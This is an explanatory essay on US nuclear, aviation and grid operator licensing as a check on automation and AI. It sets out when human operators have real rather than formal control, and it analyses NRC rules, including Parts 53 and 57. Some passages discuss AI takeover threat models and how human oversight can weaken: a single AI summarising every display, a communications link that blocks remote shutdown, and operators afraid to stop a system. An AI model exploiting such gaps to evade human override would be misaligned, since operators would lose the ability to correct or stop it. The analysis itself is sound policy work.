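# Licensing of human operators in nuclear power, aviation and grid control as a check on automation

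## What is an operator licence, and how could it check automation?

An operator licence is official permission for a person to run a hazardous system. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues certificates to pilots. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, certifies the people who direct that grid minute by minute. The legal names differ, but every holder has had to show an examiner that he or she can do the job.

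Operator licensing schemes exist to keep unqualified people away from dangerous equipment. A newer question is whether they can also keep people in charge of it. Automation, meaning any device or software that does a task a person would otherwise do, already handles most of the moment-to-moment work in reactors, airliners and grid control centres. AI, meaning automation that learns its behaviour from data, may take on more. Some people think licence requirements will stop AI from quietly taking over vital infrastructure, while others think the requirements become a formality once the licensed human only watches.

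### Three jobs

A reactor operator works at a control station in rotating shifts of 8 or 12 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, an official occupational profile revised in August 2026, lists the operator's tasks as monitoring the reactor, turbines, generators and cooling systems, adjusting power output, starting and stopping equipment, and recording instrument readings. MyFuture's *Nuclear Power Reactor Operators*, a careers guide, adds moving the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the chain reaction. When a reading looks wrong, the operator must find the cause and correct it. A senior reactor operator supervises the controls.

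An airline pilot starts the day on the ground, checking the aircraft, its weight and balance, the fuel and the weather. Takeoff and landing are the demanding parts of the flight. In between, according to the task list in VaView's *Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers*, pilots steer along the planned route "using autopilot and flight management computers" and watch gauges and warning devices. The captain may let the first officer fly but remains responsible for the aircraft. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Airline and Commercial Pilots* (2025) reports that pilots average 75 hours of flying a month and 150 hours of other duties, such as checking weather and preparing flight plans.

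A grid system operator works in a control centre, usually far from any power station, and monitors the flow of electricity across a network of lines. Most of the planned work is switching orders, which send current around a line or transformer that needs repair. The unplanned work is responding to the failure of a line or transformer, which can set off other failures and black out a region.

The two control-room jobs employ few people. The Bureau counts about 5,200 reactor operators and 8,600 power distributors and dispatchers, a wider occupation that includes system operators. It expects 4,900 and 8,700 respectively in 2035. It also notes that some dispatching tasks, such as rerouting power during an outage, are suited to automation, so it forecasts that machines will take over more of the work while the number of workers hardly changes.

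Licensing an operator is separate from approving the machine. In nuclear power, the company holds a licence for the plant, and each operator holds a personal one. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing* fact sheet, the company certifies that a candidate has met its training and experience requirements, and the NRC then examines the candidate. The operator's licence is valid only for that plant, so an operator who moves to another needs a new one. The FAA likewise approves aircraft designs and pilots separately, though pilots also need a "type rating" to fly certain aircraft. NERC's exam tests grid operators on job skills and its reliability standards, but it does not assess the quality of the control-room software.

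This separation matters for automation because a change to the machine can eliminate an operator's job without anyone changing the standards for holding it. Older airliners carried a flight engineer, a third crew member who monitored instruments and operated controls. Manufacturers automated many of those tasks, and new airliners do not need a flight engineer.

### Permission rules and staffing rules

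Suppose a harbour town has two ordinances about its swing bridge. A permission rule forbids anyone without a bridge licence from working the controls. A staffing rule requires a licensed bridge operator to be on duty in the cabin whenever the bridge is in service. For years the two rules have the same effect, because the bridge cannot move unless somebody in the cabin moves it.

Then the town buys software that tracks approaching ships, stops the traffic and swings the bridge by itself. Nobody works the controls any more, so the town could dismiss its operators without breaking or changing the permission rule. But the staffing rule still requires it to pay a licensed person to sit in the cabin.

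A lawyer might try to rescue the permission rule by arguing that whoever configures the software is "working the controls", and a good deal does turn on drafting. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* page, for instance, describes a requirement that covers everyone who operates a reactor's controls and everyone who supervises their operation. That reaches further than the bridge ordinance. It is still a permission rule, though, and if no person operates or supervises, no person needs the licence. (Reactor regulation contains staffing rules as well.)

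NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, a mandatory standard, is closer to the second ordinance. Under it, each reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, "shall staff" its real-time operating positions. The standard's stated purpose is to have certified operators in those positions. Still, the wording presupposes that such positions exist.

So a staffing rule, unlike a permission rule, still has an effect under full automation, but it guarantees little. The bridge ordinance doesn't require the town to give its operator a clear view of the river or a working lever.

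The bridge is a hypothetical example, but companies have already let AI run hazardous equipment for long stretches. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 35-day field test by Yokogawa and JSR in which an AI system ran part of a chemical plant on its own, and later use at ENEOS Materials. The AI worked through the plant's main control system, with separate safety layers around it. According to the post, AI in industry is still mostly added to existing automation and safety equipment rather than replacing it.

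### What a licensed person adds

If the town repealed its staffing rule, it could lose up to four things.

Replacing human operators with automation could mean losing their competence. An experienced operator knows, for example, how a bridge behaves in ice and notices when a sensor reports a ship that is not there. It could also mean losing the power to override the automation by stopping, replacing or refusing what it is doing.

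Human operators are also answerable. After an accident, an identifiable person has to explain what happened and may lose a licence or a job over it. An article in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law-and-technology publication, says human-oversight laws rest on the intuition that a human should be there to intervene, correct the machine and absorb the responsibility, and that the prospect of blame gives that person a reason to take precautions.

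The operator's remaining contribution is the ability to refuse an order, which checks the person giving instructions rather than the machine. If the mayor tells the operator to close the bridge on a rival's boats, she can say no, and he has to find someone else or give up. Software under the mayor's control will close the bridge unless somebody built it not to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives this point great weight for police and soldiers, arguing that a government has to stay on tolerable terms with its security forces because their members can question or refuse orders.

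One operator does not necessarily provide all four. An operator whose skills have declined is still answerable for an accident, and one with no working override can still refuse to switch the system on, if it can't start without her. A rule that keeps operators answerable may therefore preserve none of the other three, in which case an operator is blamed for what a machine did even though she could not have stopped it.

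### Real control and formal control

An operator has real control of an automated system when five conditions hold together.

1. She has independent information. She can find out what the bridge and the river are doing without relying on the software she is supposed to be checking. A window counts, and a screen fed by that same software does not.
2. She has enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act before acting stops being useful.
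3. She has sufficient skill, which means that she can swing the bridge by hand today and not merely that she could on the day of her examination.
4. She has the authority to intervene and is willing to use it. An operator who expects to lose her job over a false alarm has the authority on paper and will hesitate anyway.
5. Her override works. It cuts the software off, and it leaves the bridge in a state the town can cope with.

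An operator has only formal control when she has legal authority over the system but one or more of these conditions is missing. Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another, so even a superbly trained operator has only formal control if she gets three seconds when she needs thirty.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, applies a similar test to the machine. It would accept higher autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and where they keep authority over high-consequence decisions. It should probably list skill separately, because a timely handover doesn't help someone who can no longer do the job. The forum post on human fallback reports, at second hand, that in highly automated settings such as aviation, crews "nominally in charge" struggle to fly by hand when the automation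 suddenly drops out. The JOLT Digest article similarly argues that legislation, including the EU AI Act and a California proposal on critical infrastructure, requires a human to be present to oversee the AI but does too little to make that person capable of overseeing it.

The fifth condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation might fail, points out that an organisation can keep both its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it while intervention becomes steadily more difficult, because nothing else is left that could do the system's work. People are then afraid to stop the system even though the stop button still works. The paper does not treat this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, people who have kept their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make stopping less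 disruptive.

### The dispute

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about whole societies, chiefly their economies, cultures and states, rather than control rooms. But it contains the most developed case that human participation is itself a safeguard, and that the safeguard is temporary. In the argument below, Kulveit and colleagues use the "alignment" of a social system to mean how far it gives people what they want.

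1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing about such systems guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them serving people. One is explicit action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit: the systems cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative.
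3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both of these weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one makes failure in the others more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the profits on lobbying.
6. Therefore, if AI goes on displacing people, humanity is likely to end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

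Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system plots anything, because a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that does not. To support the implicit half of the second premise, they point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and are less responsive to those citizens. They list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among possible remedies, but they expect limits on AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

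*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this position, along with a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

The sceptic's reply has no standard text, but *Takeover Not Required* (2025) collects the usual versions in order to rebut them. It is a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Sceptics argue that people will not let AI into crucial systems such as the power grid, or will keep control of it if they do. If control slips, sceptics expect people to remove the AI, if necessary by shutting down parts of the grid or the economy. They also assume that people will take all these steps in time.

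Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more careful relative of that position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. They also argue that safety concerns, often backed by regulation, already slow the spread of AI wherever mistakes are costly. Their examples include medical devices, criminal-risk prediction and self-driving cars. They do not rest the case on operator licences, and apparently no one else has done so in print either, but the argument is easy to assemble:

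1. To take over a reactor, an airliner or the grid, an AI system would have to displace the people at the controls, or get them to do what it wants.
2. The law requires licensed people at those controls.
3. Those people know the system, can override the automation, answer personally for the result and can refuse improper orders.
4. Removing them would mean changing the law or breaking it, and other people would notice either one.
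5. Therefore AI cannot take over these systems quietly.

The conclusion applies only to a quiet takeover of particular systems. Someone could accept it and still fear an open takeover, or a takeover of something that no licensed person runs.

In both arguments, human control comes from a system's need for people, but the need has different sources. For Kulveit and colleagues, it comes from production and ends when a machine can do the work better or more cheaply. A staffing rule creates the need by law, so a utility bound by one must keep a certified operator on shift, even if its software could manage alone, for as long as legislators and regulators leave the rule in place.

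## What does the law require of people who run today's nuclear reactors?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the statute behind American reactor regulation, defines an operator as "any individual who manipulates the controls" of a nuclear facility. Under the Act's definitions (govinfo's official text, *§ 2014. Definitions*), a "person" can be a corporation or a government agency, but an operator must be an individual, which presumably means a human being. Section 107 (FindLaw, *§ 2137. Operators' licenses*) requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing operators, decide what qualifications they need, issue the licences and suspend them for violations when it sees fit.

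The two provisions govern who may work the controls, but neither requires anyone to do so. The NRC's own regulations require people to be present, and the agency can amend those regulations without a new act of Congress.

### Who has to be in the control room

The main provision is section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which lists conditions that apply to every power reactor's licence. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

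Paragraph (i) is another permission rule, this time addressed to the company. The company may not let anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls, with exceptions for trainees and fuel handlers who work under a licensed person's supervision. "Controls" here means only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away. Other equipment can affect the reactor indirectly. Opening a steam valve, for instance, can cool the water that returns to the core and so raise the power. Under paragraph (j), people may use such equipment only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls.

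Paragraph (i) is more naturally read as restricting which people may work the controls, and leaving automatic control to the rules on plant design. If "anyone" in the paragraph included computer programs, the rule would be a major barrier to AI, but it would also outlaw equipment that reactors already have. The NRC's rules for individual operators, in eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, include "malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity" among the events that operators practise for, so the NRC clearly expects some plants to have such systems.

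Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator or senior operator to "be present at the controls at all times" while the plant is operating. A senior operator may both work the controls and direct other operators. Paragraph (m) sets the minimum crew on site for each shift, which depends on the number of reactors, or "units", and the number of control rooms.

| Plant | Units operating | Senior operators | Operators |
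|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | None | 1 | 1 |
| One unit | One | 2 | 2 |
| Two units, one control room | One | 2 | 3 |
| Two units, one control room | Two | 2 | 3 |
| Two units, two control rooms | One | 2 | 3 |
| Two units, two control rooms | Two | 3 | 4 |

Unless a unit is in cold shutdown or refuelling, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, in addition to the person at the controls. When workers load or move fuel in the core, a senior operator has to supervise them directly and may have no other duties.

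The NRC published the crew minimums in July 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its supporting document for a newer set of rules, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, says the purpose of the minimums is to have enough licensed people on shift to respond to normal and emergency conditions. Nothing in the rule suggests that the NRC was trying to limit automation, but it does limit how much a company can save on payroll by automating. A company that automated every routine task at a one-unit plant would still need four licensed people on every shift.

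Paragraph (k) does not require any of those four people to use the controls, so an operator who sat at them for a year without touching anything would satisfy it.

### How a candidate gets a licence, and keeps it

Under Part 55, a person can apply to become a reactor operator only if the company that will employ them requests the examinations in writing and shows that it needs another operator.

A physician first examines the applicant, and the company certifies the result to the NRC. If she falls short of the medical standard, the NRC can attach conditions to her licence instead of refusing it. She must be examined again every two years.

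The company that runs the plant trains each applicant for an operator's license. Before applying, she must carry out at least five significant control manipulations that change the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator. The simulator must reproduce the plant's control room, use the plant's procedures and model the reactor's most recent load of fuel.

Ruth then takes two examinations. The written one draws on 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to radiation safety. One is the plant's control and safety systems, including their failure modes and "automatic and manual features", so Ruth has to understand what the automation does and how it can go wrong. The written exam for senior operators draws on seven more subjects, including how to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure in an emergency.

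The operating test consists of a walk through the plant and a session usually held on the simulator. Ruth may have to bring the reactor from shutdown up to a given power level, identify alarms and respond to them, keep heat flowing out of the core, and operate the controls in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Examiners also look at how she works with the rest of the crew.

The company can run part of the NRC examination itself. It may write, supervise and grade the written paper if it follows the NRC's standards and the NRC approves the paper beforehand. It may also draft the operating test, but Part 55 does not authorize it to grade that test. Candidates who fail can reapply after two months. After a second failure they must wait six months, and after each later failure two years.

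If Ruth passes, her licence lasts six years and covers only the controls it specifies. To keep it active, she must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. If she falls short, she must spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before resuming her duties.

Those shifts need not include any manual work. Part 55 counts an operator as active if she fills a crew position that requires a licence and carries out its duties, which may consist largely of watching. The manual practice comes from requalification, a training programme that repeats at least every two years and includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test.

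The standard programme is quite specific about what operators must practise. Every year it includes:

- starting up and shutting down the reactor;
- changing power by 10 per cent or more with the control rods or coolant flow in manual;
- responding to a loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor system.

On a two-year cycle, the standard list adds failures of the automation and instruments, such as a lost channel of the protection system, a faulty neutron detector or control rods that will not move. Operators can do most of this on a simulator, and senior operators get credit for directing someone else at the controls. A company need not follow the standard list if the NRC approves a programme that the company designs from its own analysis of the job.

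The NRC can revoke, suspend or modify Ruth's licence for a false statement in her application, a violation of the rules, illegal drugs, or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. Wilful violations can also bring criminal penalties. Even without misconduct or a decision by the NRC, her licence expires when she leaves the company or if the company determines that she no longer needs it.

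### What the machine does and what the crew does

In a large reactor, the protection system handles the most urgent safety work. It measures neutron levels, temperatures, pressures and flows through several redundant channels. When enough channels (often two out of four) pass a preset limit, the system trips the reactor, shutting down the chain reaction without needing an operator's approval. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, circuit breakers open and cut power to the mechanisms holding the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds.

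After a trip, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first around 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so the core still needs cooling. Related safety systems can start emergency pumps, close valves in the pipes that leave the containment building, and start diesel generators if the outside power supply fails.

After a trip, the crew first checks that all this has happened. If the rods have not gone in, the operators trip the reactor by hand, and if a pump has not started, they start it. They then follow written emergency procedures to find out what went wrong, cool the plant at a controlled rate and choose which equipment to use over the following hours. These later stages need a good deal of human judgement, although the procedures guide most of it.

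Operators have much more freedom to start a protective action than to stop one. An operator can trip the reactor whenever she thinks it necessary, using switches that depend on as little of the automatic equipment as possible. But under IEEE 603, an engineering standard that NRC regulations incorporate, a protective action must run to completion once it has started, and an operator has to take a deliberate step to return the system to normal. Many older plants follow the standard's predecessor. Emergency procedures also specify when the crew may cut back emergency cooling, which the crew at Three Mile Island did too early in 1979. Typically, the water in the reactor must be below boiling by a safe margin, and the crew must have another way to remove heat.

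This arrangement makes sense for reactors, because an unnecessary trip costs the company money, while interrupting a safety action can destroy the core. It would also be useful against a misbehaving AI controller. Ruth could trip the reactor without understanding what the AI was doing or out-arguing it, but her switch would have to be one the AI could not interfere with. The NRC's general design criteria already require companies to separate protection systems from ordinary control systems so that a failure in one does not disable the other, and much would depend on how strictly the NRC applied that principle to AI. After the trip, she would still need pumps, valves and electricity to remove the heat, and an AI that ran those could cause trouble even with the reactor shut down.

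### Breaking the rules in an emergency

A reactor's licence comes with technical specifications that set detailed limits on how the company may run the plant. One restricts how fast operators may cool the reactor vessel, since sudden cooling stresses the steel. If a leak made faster cooling urgent, obeying the limit could be more dangerous than exceeding it.

Paragraph (x) of section 50.54 deals with such cases. The company may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications if three things are true: there is an emergency, the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would protect people as well is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) adds that a licensed senior operator, at least, must approve the action before anyone takes it. (At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may do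 so instead.)

Paragraph (y) comes closer than anything else in section 50.54 to reserving a decision for human judgement, because it requires a person to decide, whereas paragraph (k) requires only that a person be present. An AI system could recommend exceeding the cooling limit, and might work out that this was necessary before anyone else did, but a licensed person would have to approve it. The law does not ensure that this person considers the decision carefully. A senior operator with two minutes to decide and a confident recommendation on the screen may simply agree to it.

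A second emergency provision, paragraph (dd), lets a company depart from its licence in a national security emergency when the action is immediately needed to meet objectives that the national command authority has designated through the NRC. An Act of Congress or a presidential order establishes such an emergency. The requirement for a senior operator's approval refers only to departures under paragraph (x), so it appears not to apply here. This affects the operator's ability to refuse an order, which is one of the four things a licensed person adds. A senior operator can legally veto a departure from the plant's limits in an ordinary emergency, but in a national security emergency she may only have the practical power to leave the controls alone.

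### How much control operators have in practice

Measured against the five conditions for real control, today's large reactors do fairly well, but the operator rules deserve only part of the credit.

Part 55's requirements help most with operators' skill. Few occupations require experienced people to pass a practical test every year on a simulator of their own workplace with the automation broken. It is uncertain whether simulator practice makes up for long, quiet shifts spent mostly monitoring, and nothing in Part 55 settles that.

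Operators have time to make decisions largely because of the protection system. Designers of large reactors generally rely on automatic equipment rather than human action in the first minutes of an accident. This automation gives operators more control because it leaves them the decisions that people can make in time. A regulator who wanted to preserve that control would have no reason to object to this kind of automation.

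Independent information and a working override depend mainly on equipment. Section 50.54 does not require the person at the controls to have an instrument that bypasses the automation, and it does not mention a trip switch. Other rules and standards cover redundant instruments and manual switches. If a company routed every control-room display through one AI system that summarised the state of the plant, its operators would keep their licences and its shifts would have the right number of people, but the crew would lose its independent view of the reactor. Only the NRC's review of the equipment could prevent such a change.

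The remaining condition is that operators have authority and are willing to use it. Senior operators have plenty of authority on paper. Their willingness is more doubtful, because Ruth's employer can end her licence by dismissing her or deciding it no longer needs her. A separate NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.7, gives her some protection by forbidding companies from retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns or refuse to break nuclear safety law. It would help her most after a clear violation, and probably less if she had tripped the reactor on a mistaken suspicion.

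### Changes the NRC has proposed

Both sets of rules may soon change. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and the agency has since published a series of proposals.

The largest proposal, a 553-page document combining 17 measures, came on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that it would amend eight parts of the NRC's regulations, including Part 50, which contains the staffing rule, but not Part 55. The article does not list control-room staffing among the main subjects, which are construction, design changes, siting, emergency preparedness, licence renewal, quality assurance, decommissioning funds and fuel. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the commissioners should review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

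A second proposal, of 11 September 2026, does concern operators. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), it would apply to both existing and new plants and would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". Those words fit Part 55 better than section 50.54 because they refer to licensing people, not to crew size, but they could cover anything from a simpler application form to a different examination. The present rules remain in force for now.

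The way the NRC is making this change gives some evidence on whether anyone could remove operators quietly. The agency has to publish its proposal and take comments, in this case for 30 days, and its staff will hold a public meeting. But the item on control-room staff is the third of ten in the agency's summary, between the expiry dates of design approvals and the procedure for imposing new requirements on existing plants. The agency could therefore weaken the operator rules in public with very few people outside the industry noticing.

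New kinds of reactor may not need crews like Ruth's. Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial plants, adds a third kind of licence holder who may work the controls, listed in the eCFR as a "generally licensed reactor operator". The NRC has also proposed separate rules for very small reactors, Part 57, and National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the agency has asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation.

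## When may a reactor run without operators whose actions matter to safety?

The table that sets crew sizes for today's plants covers at most two reactors per control room. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, wanted to run twelve small reactors from a single room. Scaling up the crew required for two reactors would have meant 30 licensed people on every shift.

In 2020 the NRC accepted a crew of six for NuScale's twelve-reactor plant, and in 2021 it approved a staffing plan with a crew of one reactor operator and two senior operators. That is one licensed person for every four reactors, compared with five for every two at an existing plant with a shared control room. NuScale argued that its reactors, which sit in a pool of water, don't need pumps or anyone's help to keep the core cool in the accidents that designers have to analyse, because valves open and water circulates by natural convection.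 It also put crews through demanding scenarios on a simulator to show that three people could keep up. No NuScale plant is operating yet, so the three-person crew has been tested only on simulated reactors.

The approvals cut the number of operators, but those three people would still hold ordinary Part 55 licences, with the usual NRC examination and medical. Two newer sets of rules, Part 53 and the proposed Part 57, also change the licensing requirements for plants that can show they don't need their operators in an accident.

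### Part 53 and the self-reliant plant

Part 53, an optional route to a licence for any commercial plant, took effect on 29 April 2026. The eCFR's *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) divides plants that use this route into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" has a design that passes a five-part test in section 53.800. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" and needs individually licensed operators and senior operators, much as today's plants do. The NRC decides which class a plant belongs to when it approves the plant's operating licence.

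To pass the test in section 53.800, a plant must, in outline, be able to get through an accident by itself. The design has to meet its radiation limits, carry out its safety functions and keep adequate "defence in depth", all without human action. The eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) defines defence in depth as independent layers of protection, so that safety never rests on one layer alone. Credible human mistakes must also not be able to disable the features that the plant relies on. This last requirement is the most demanding, because a reactor that can cool itself could still fail the test if a technician could stop the cooling by shutting the wrong valve.

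A self-reliant plant uses generally licensed reactor operators, or GLROs. The NRC licenses them as a class, so they don't apply individually or take an NRC-run examination. The company trains and examines them instead. A GLRO may work the controls and direct other GLROs, so the job is roughly that of a senior operator.

Part 53 keeps a rule on who may operate the controls and a rule on staffing. The eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* (2026) adds generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs) to the people who may manipulate the controls, and requires the company to maintain the crew described in its approved staffing plan until it has permanently shut down the reactor and removed the fuel. The regulation no longer fixes the size of that crew, so each company must propose a number and justify it.

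GLROs have a few duties that nobody else at the plant can perform. A GLRO must directly supervise any work that alters the core, and have no other duties at the time, unless the plant is a type that refuels while running. A GLRO must also approve any emergency action that departs from the plant's licence.

Anyone could comment on the draft of Part 53. The NRC (2026) received 152 submissions containing 915 separate comments, and its replies on staffing, training and human factors run to about 30 pages. But at least 54 of the submissions came from two people, which suggests that few people read the draft closely.

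### Letting the customer set the power

Suppose a copper mine in Nevada buys a 5-megawatt reactor. When the ore crusher starts, the mine's software signals the reactor to supply another megawatt, and the reactor does so without any action by a person. This is load following, the automatic change of a reactor's output in response to outside signals.

Large American reactors are not allowed to work this way. An operator can change power by hand when a grid dispatcher telephones, but the NRC reads section 50.54 as forbidding a reactor from responding automatically to outside signals, presumably because the sender would in effect be operating the controls without a licence. So the old permission rule does prevent one kind of automation.

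Part 53 lifts the ban. Paragraph (f) of section 53.740 permits load following if at least one of the following can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation, or that the state of the equipment rules out:

- an automatic protection system with more cautious trip settings than the safety case otherwise relies on;
- an automated control system;
- an operator, senior operator or GLRO.

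Only one of the three safeguards is required, so the plant can rely on the automated control system alone, with no licensed person in a position to refuse. During load following, the same paragraph also lifts the requirement that a licensed person monitor the plant while anyone operates equipment that could affect the reactor indirectly.

Suppose the mine's software requests full power while one of the reactor's coolant circulators is out for repair. The control system should detect that the circulator is unavailable and reject the request. If it wrongly accepts, power rises until the reactor reaches one of the ordinary protection system's limits and trips. A GLRO may be on duty under the staffing plan and may notice in time, but the company could have satisfied paragraph (f) without giving her any means of blocking the request.

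The paragraph doesn't require the system that rejects unsafe demands to be separate from the system that carries out safe ones. One program could receive a demand, check that it is safe and move the rods. The paragraph doesn't exclude AI either, because Part 53 defines automation as a device or system that "accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task", which covers a learned controller as well as a thermostat. This is probably the clearest provision in American reactor law that lets a machine do a protective job a licensed person would otherwise do, although the job is narrow and the protection system remains as a backup.

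### Part 57 and the 1 rem line

The NRC proposed Part 57 on 1 May 2026 for microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and for other reactors that pose similarly small risks. According to NRC slides, a design would have to meet two entry criteria. One of them, a limit of 1 rem on the radiation dose to people outside the site in an accident, would determine what kind of operators the plant needs.

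A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and Americans receive about a third of one each year from natural sources. Federal guidance begins to recommend sheltering or evacuation at one rem. The corresponding reference dose in the siting rules for large reactors is 25 rem.

Like Part 53, the draft rule in NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) has two classes of plant. A plant is "operator-dependent" if somebody has to act to keep the dose within the limit, and it would need individually licensed people. If nobody has to act, the plant is "operator-independent" and could use GLROs.

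As the NRC describes it, this test is simpler than the one in Part 53. It covers whether an operator must act correctly, but not whether an operator could make a serious mistake. A reactor that needs no operator action to stay safe could therefore pass even if an operator's error could make it unsafe. The NRC addresses such errors separately, by requiring extra attention to control-room design at locations where a credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose over the limit.

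The table compares the two kinds of licence as Part 57 would set them up.

| | Individual licence, operator-dependent plant | General licence, operator-independent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | The company or the NRC, with an examination the NRC has approved; the NRC decides on each licence | The company, under a programme the NRC has approved |
| Medical fitness | A physician examines each operator | No medical requirement |
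| Simulator | A partial simulator, or the plant itself, may replace a full simulator | The same |
| Reporting of names | Each person applies to the NRC | The company lists its GLROs once a year |
| Emergency authority | A senior operator may approve a departure from the plant's licence | A GLRO may approve it |
| Manual shutdown | The operator must be able to start one immediately | The same |

GLROs would have no fixed annual operating test or two-yearly written exam, because the company would propose its own methods of re-examination. The NRC would inspect GLRO training without approving it beforehand. A company could excuse an experienced recruit from some or all of the first examination, if its approved programme allowed it. Because the NRC would receive the list of GLROs only once a year, it might not know for months who was running a particular reactor. It could still suspend a GLRO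 or bar her from operating under the general licence.

The licence would also remain valid as long as the holder's job might someday require moving the reactivity controls by hand, even though the NRC expects that at some plants "very long periods may elapse" before anyone needs to do so. The company would have to run a programme to keep its GLROs proficient, but could largely decide its content. Of the five conditions for real control, the proposal weakens skill the most.

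The proposed Part 57 handles information and manual override better than its reputation might suggest. Every Part 57 plant would have to display the state of its safety functions and safety systems, any possible core damage and any leak of radioactive material. Both operators and generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs) would have to be able to shut the reactor down immediately by hand. Part 57 would put these equipment requirements in the same subpart as the operator licensing rules.

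### Nobody on site

Part 57 would allow "off site or autonomous operation", according to the NRC's summary, *Proposed Part 57*. A company could put a reactor in a populated area, and the NRC would rely on targeted inspections instead of the full-time inspectors it stations at large plants.

Under one of the NRC's smaller provisions, a company whose plant has no staff on site and uses more highly enriched fuel would have to check its stock of nuclear material every six months, because no one would be there to notice a loss. For remote plants with very small crews, the NRC is concerned about groupthink and about random drug tests becoming predictable. It suggests that colleagues elsewhere watch the crew by video, and it would require companies that cannot keep the tests unpredictable to pool their workers with those of other companies for testing.

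The proposal would replace the fixed crew table with a staffing plan for each plant. The company would have to support the plan with an analysis of the work, and the NRC would have to approve it. Later changes to the plan would need a licence amendment. The NRC's explanation gives no minimum number of people per reactor. In *NRC Part 57*, a personal newsletter that favours the proposal, genathekernel writes that a single licensed operator could in theory run an entire fleet remotely.

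One person might easily oversee 20 identical reactors on an ordinary day. If each reactor needed ten minutes of attention, the work would take a little over three hours. But problems at identical reactors are not independent. A winter storm could disturb a dozen at once, and a faulty software update could disturb all 20 within a minute. A staffing plan based on average workload would not account for this, so a sensible reviewer would ask how the operator would cope on the worst day.

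Distance also complicates the override, because a remote operator's shutdown command travels over a communications link and whoever controls the link can block it. The plant would need either a separate path for that command or a reactor that shuts itself down when contact is lost. Part 57 would require a cybersecurity programme scaled to the potential consequences of an attack.

None of this was law in early October 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC described a different rule, on test data, as its first major change to reactor regulations following Executive Order 14300. The order gives the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue the final version, but it may come later. Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, telling a Reuters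 reporter that the overhaul would continue "well into next year", though he was speaking of the whole programme.

### Why the NRC thinks this is safe

The NRC's case relies more on physics than on software. Microreactors often have inherent and passive safety features, which depend on the properties of materials or on forces such as gravity instead of on pumps and operators' decisions. In many designs, the chain reaction weakens as the fuel heats up, so a rise in power tends to correct itself.

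The second part of the argument concerns heat after shutdown. The mine's 5-megawatt reactor would produce about 15 megawatts of heat when running. A day after shutdown, radioactive decay in the fuel would still produce roughly half a per cent of that, or 75 kilowatts, about as much as 50 domestic space heaters. A small core can often lose that much heat through its walls. A large reactor still produces some 15 megawatts a day after shutdown, which is far too much to lose that way.

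If this reasoning holds for a given design, an operator who is slow, poorly trained or asleep can't cause a serious release by failing to act, so it makes little sense to test her as though she could. Similarly, the NRC would not require a medical examination for GLROs because it does not expect them to have a role in the plant's safety functions.

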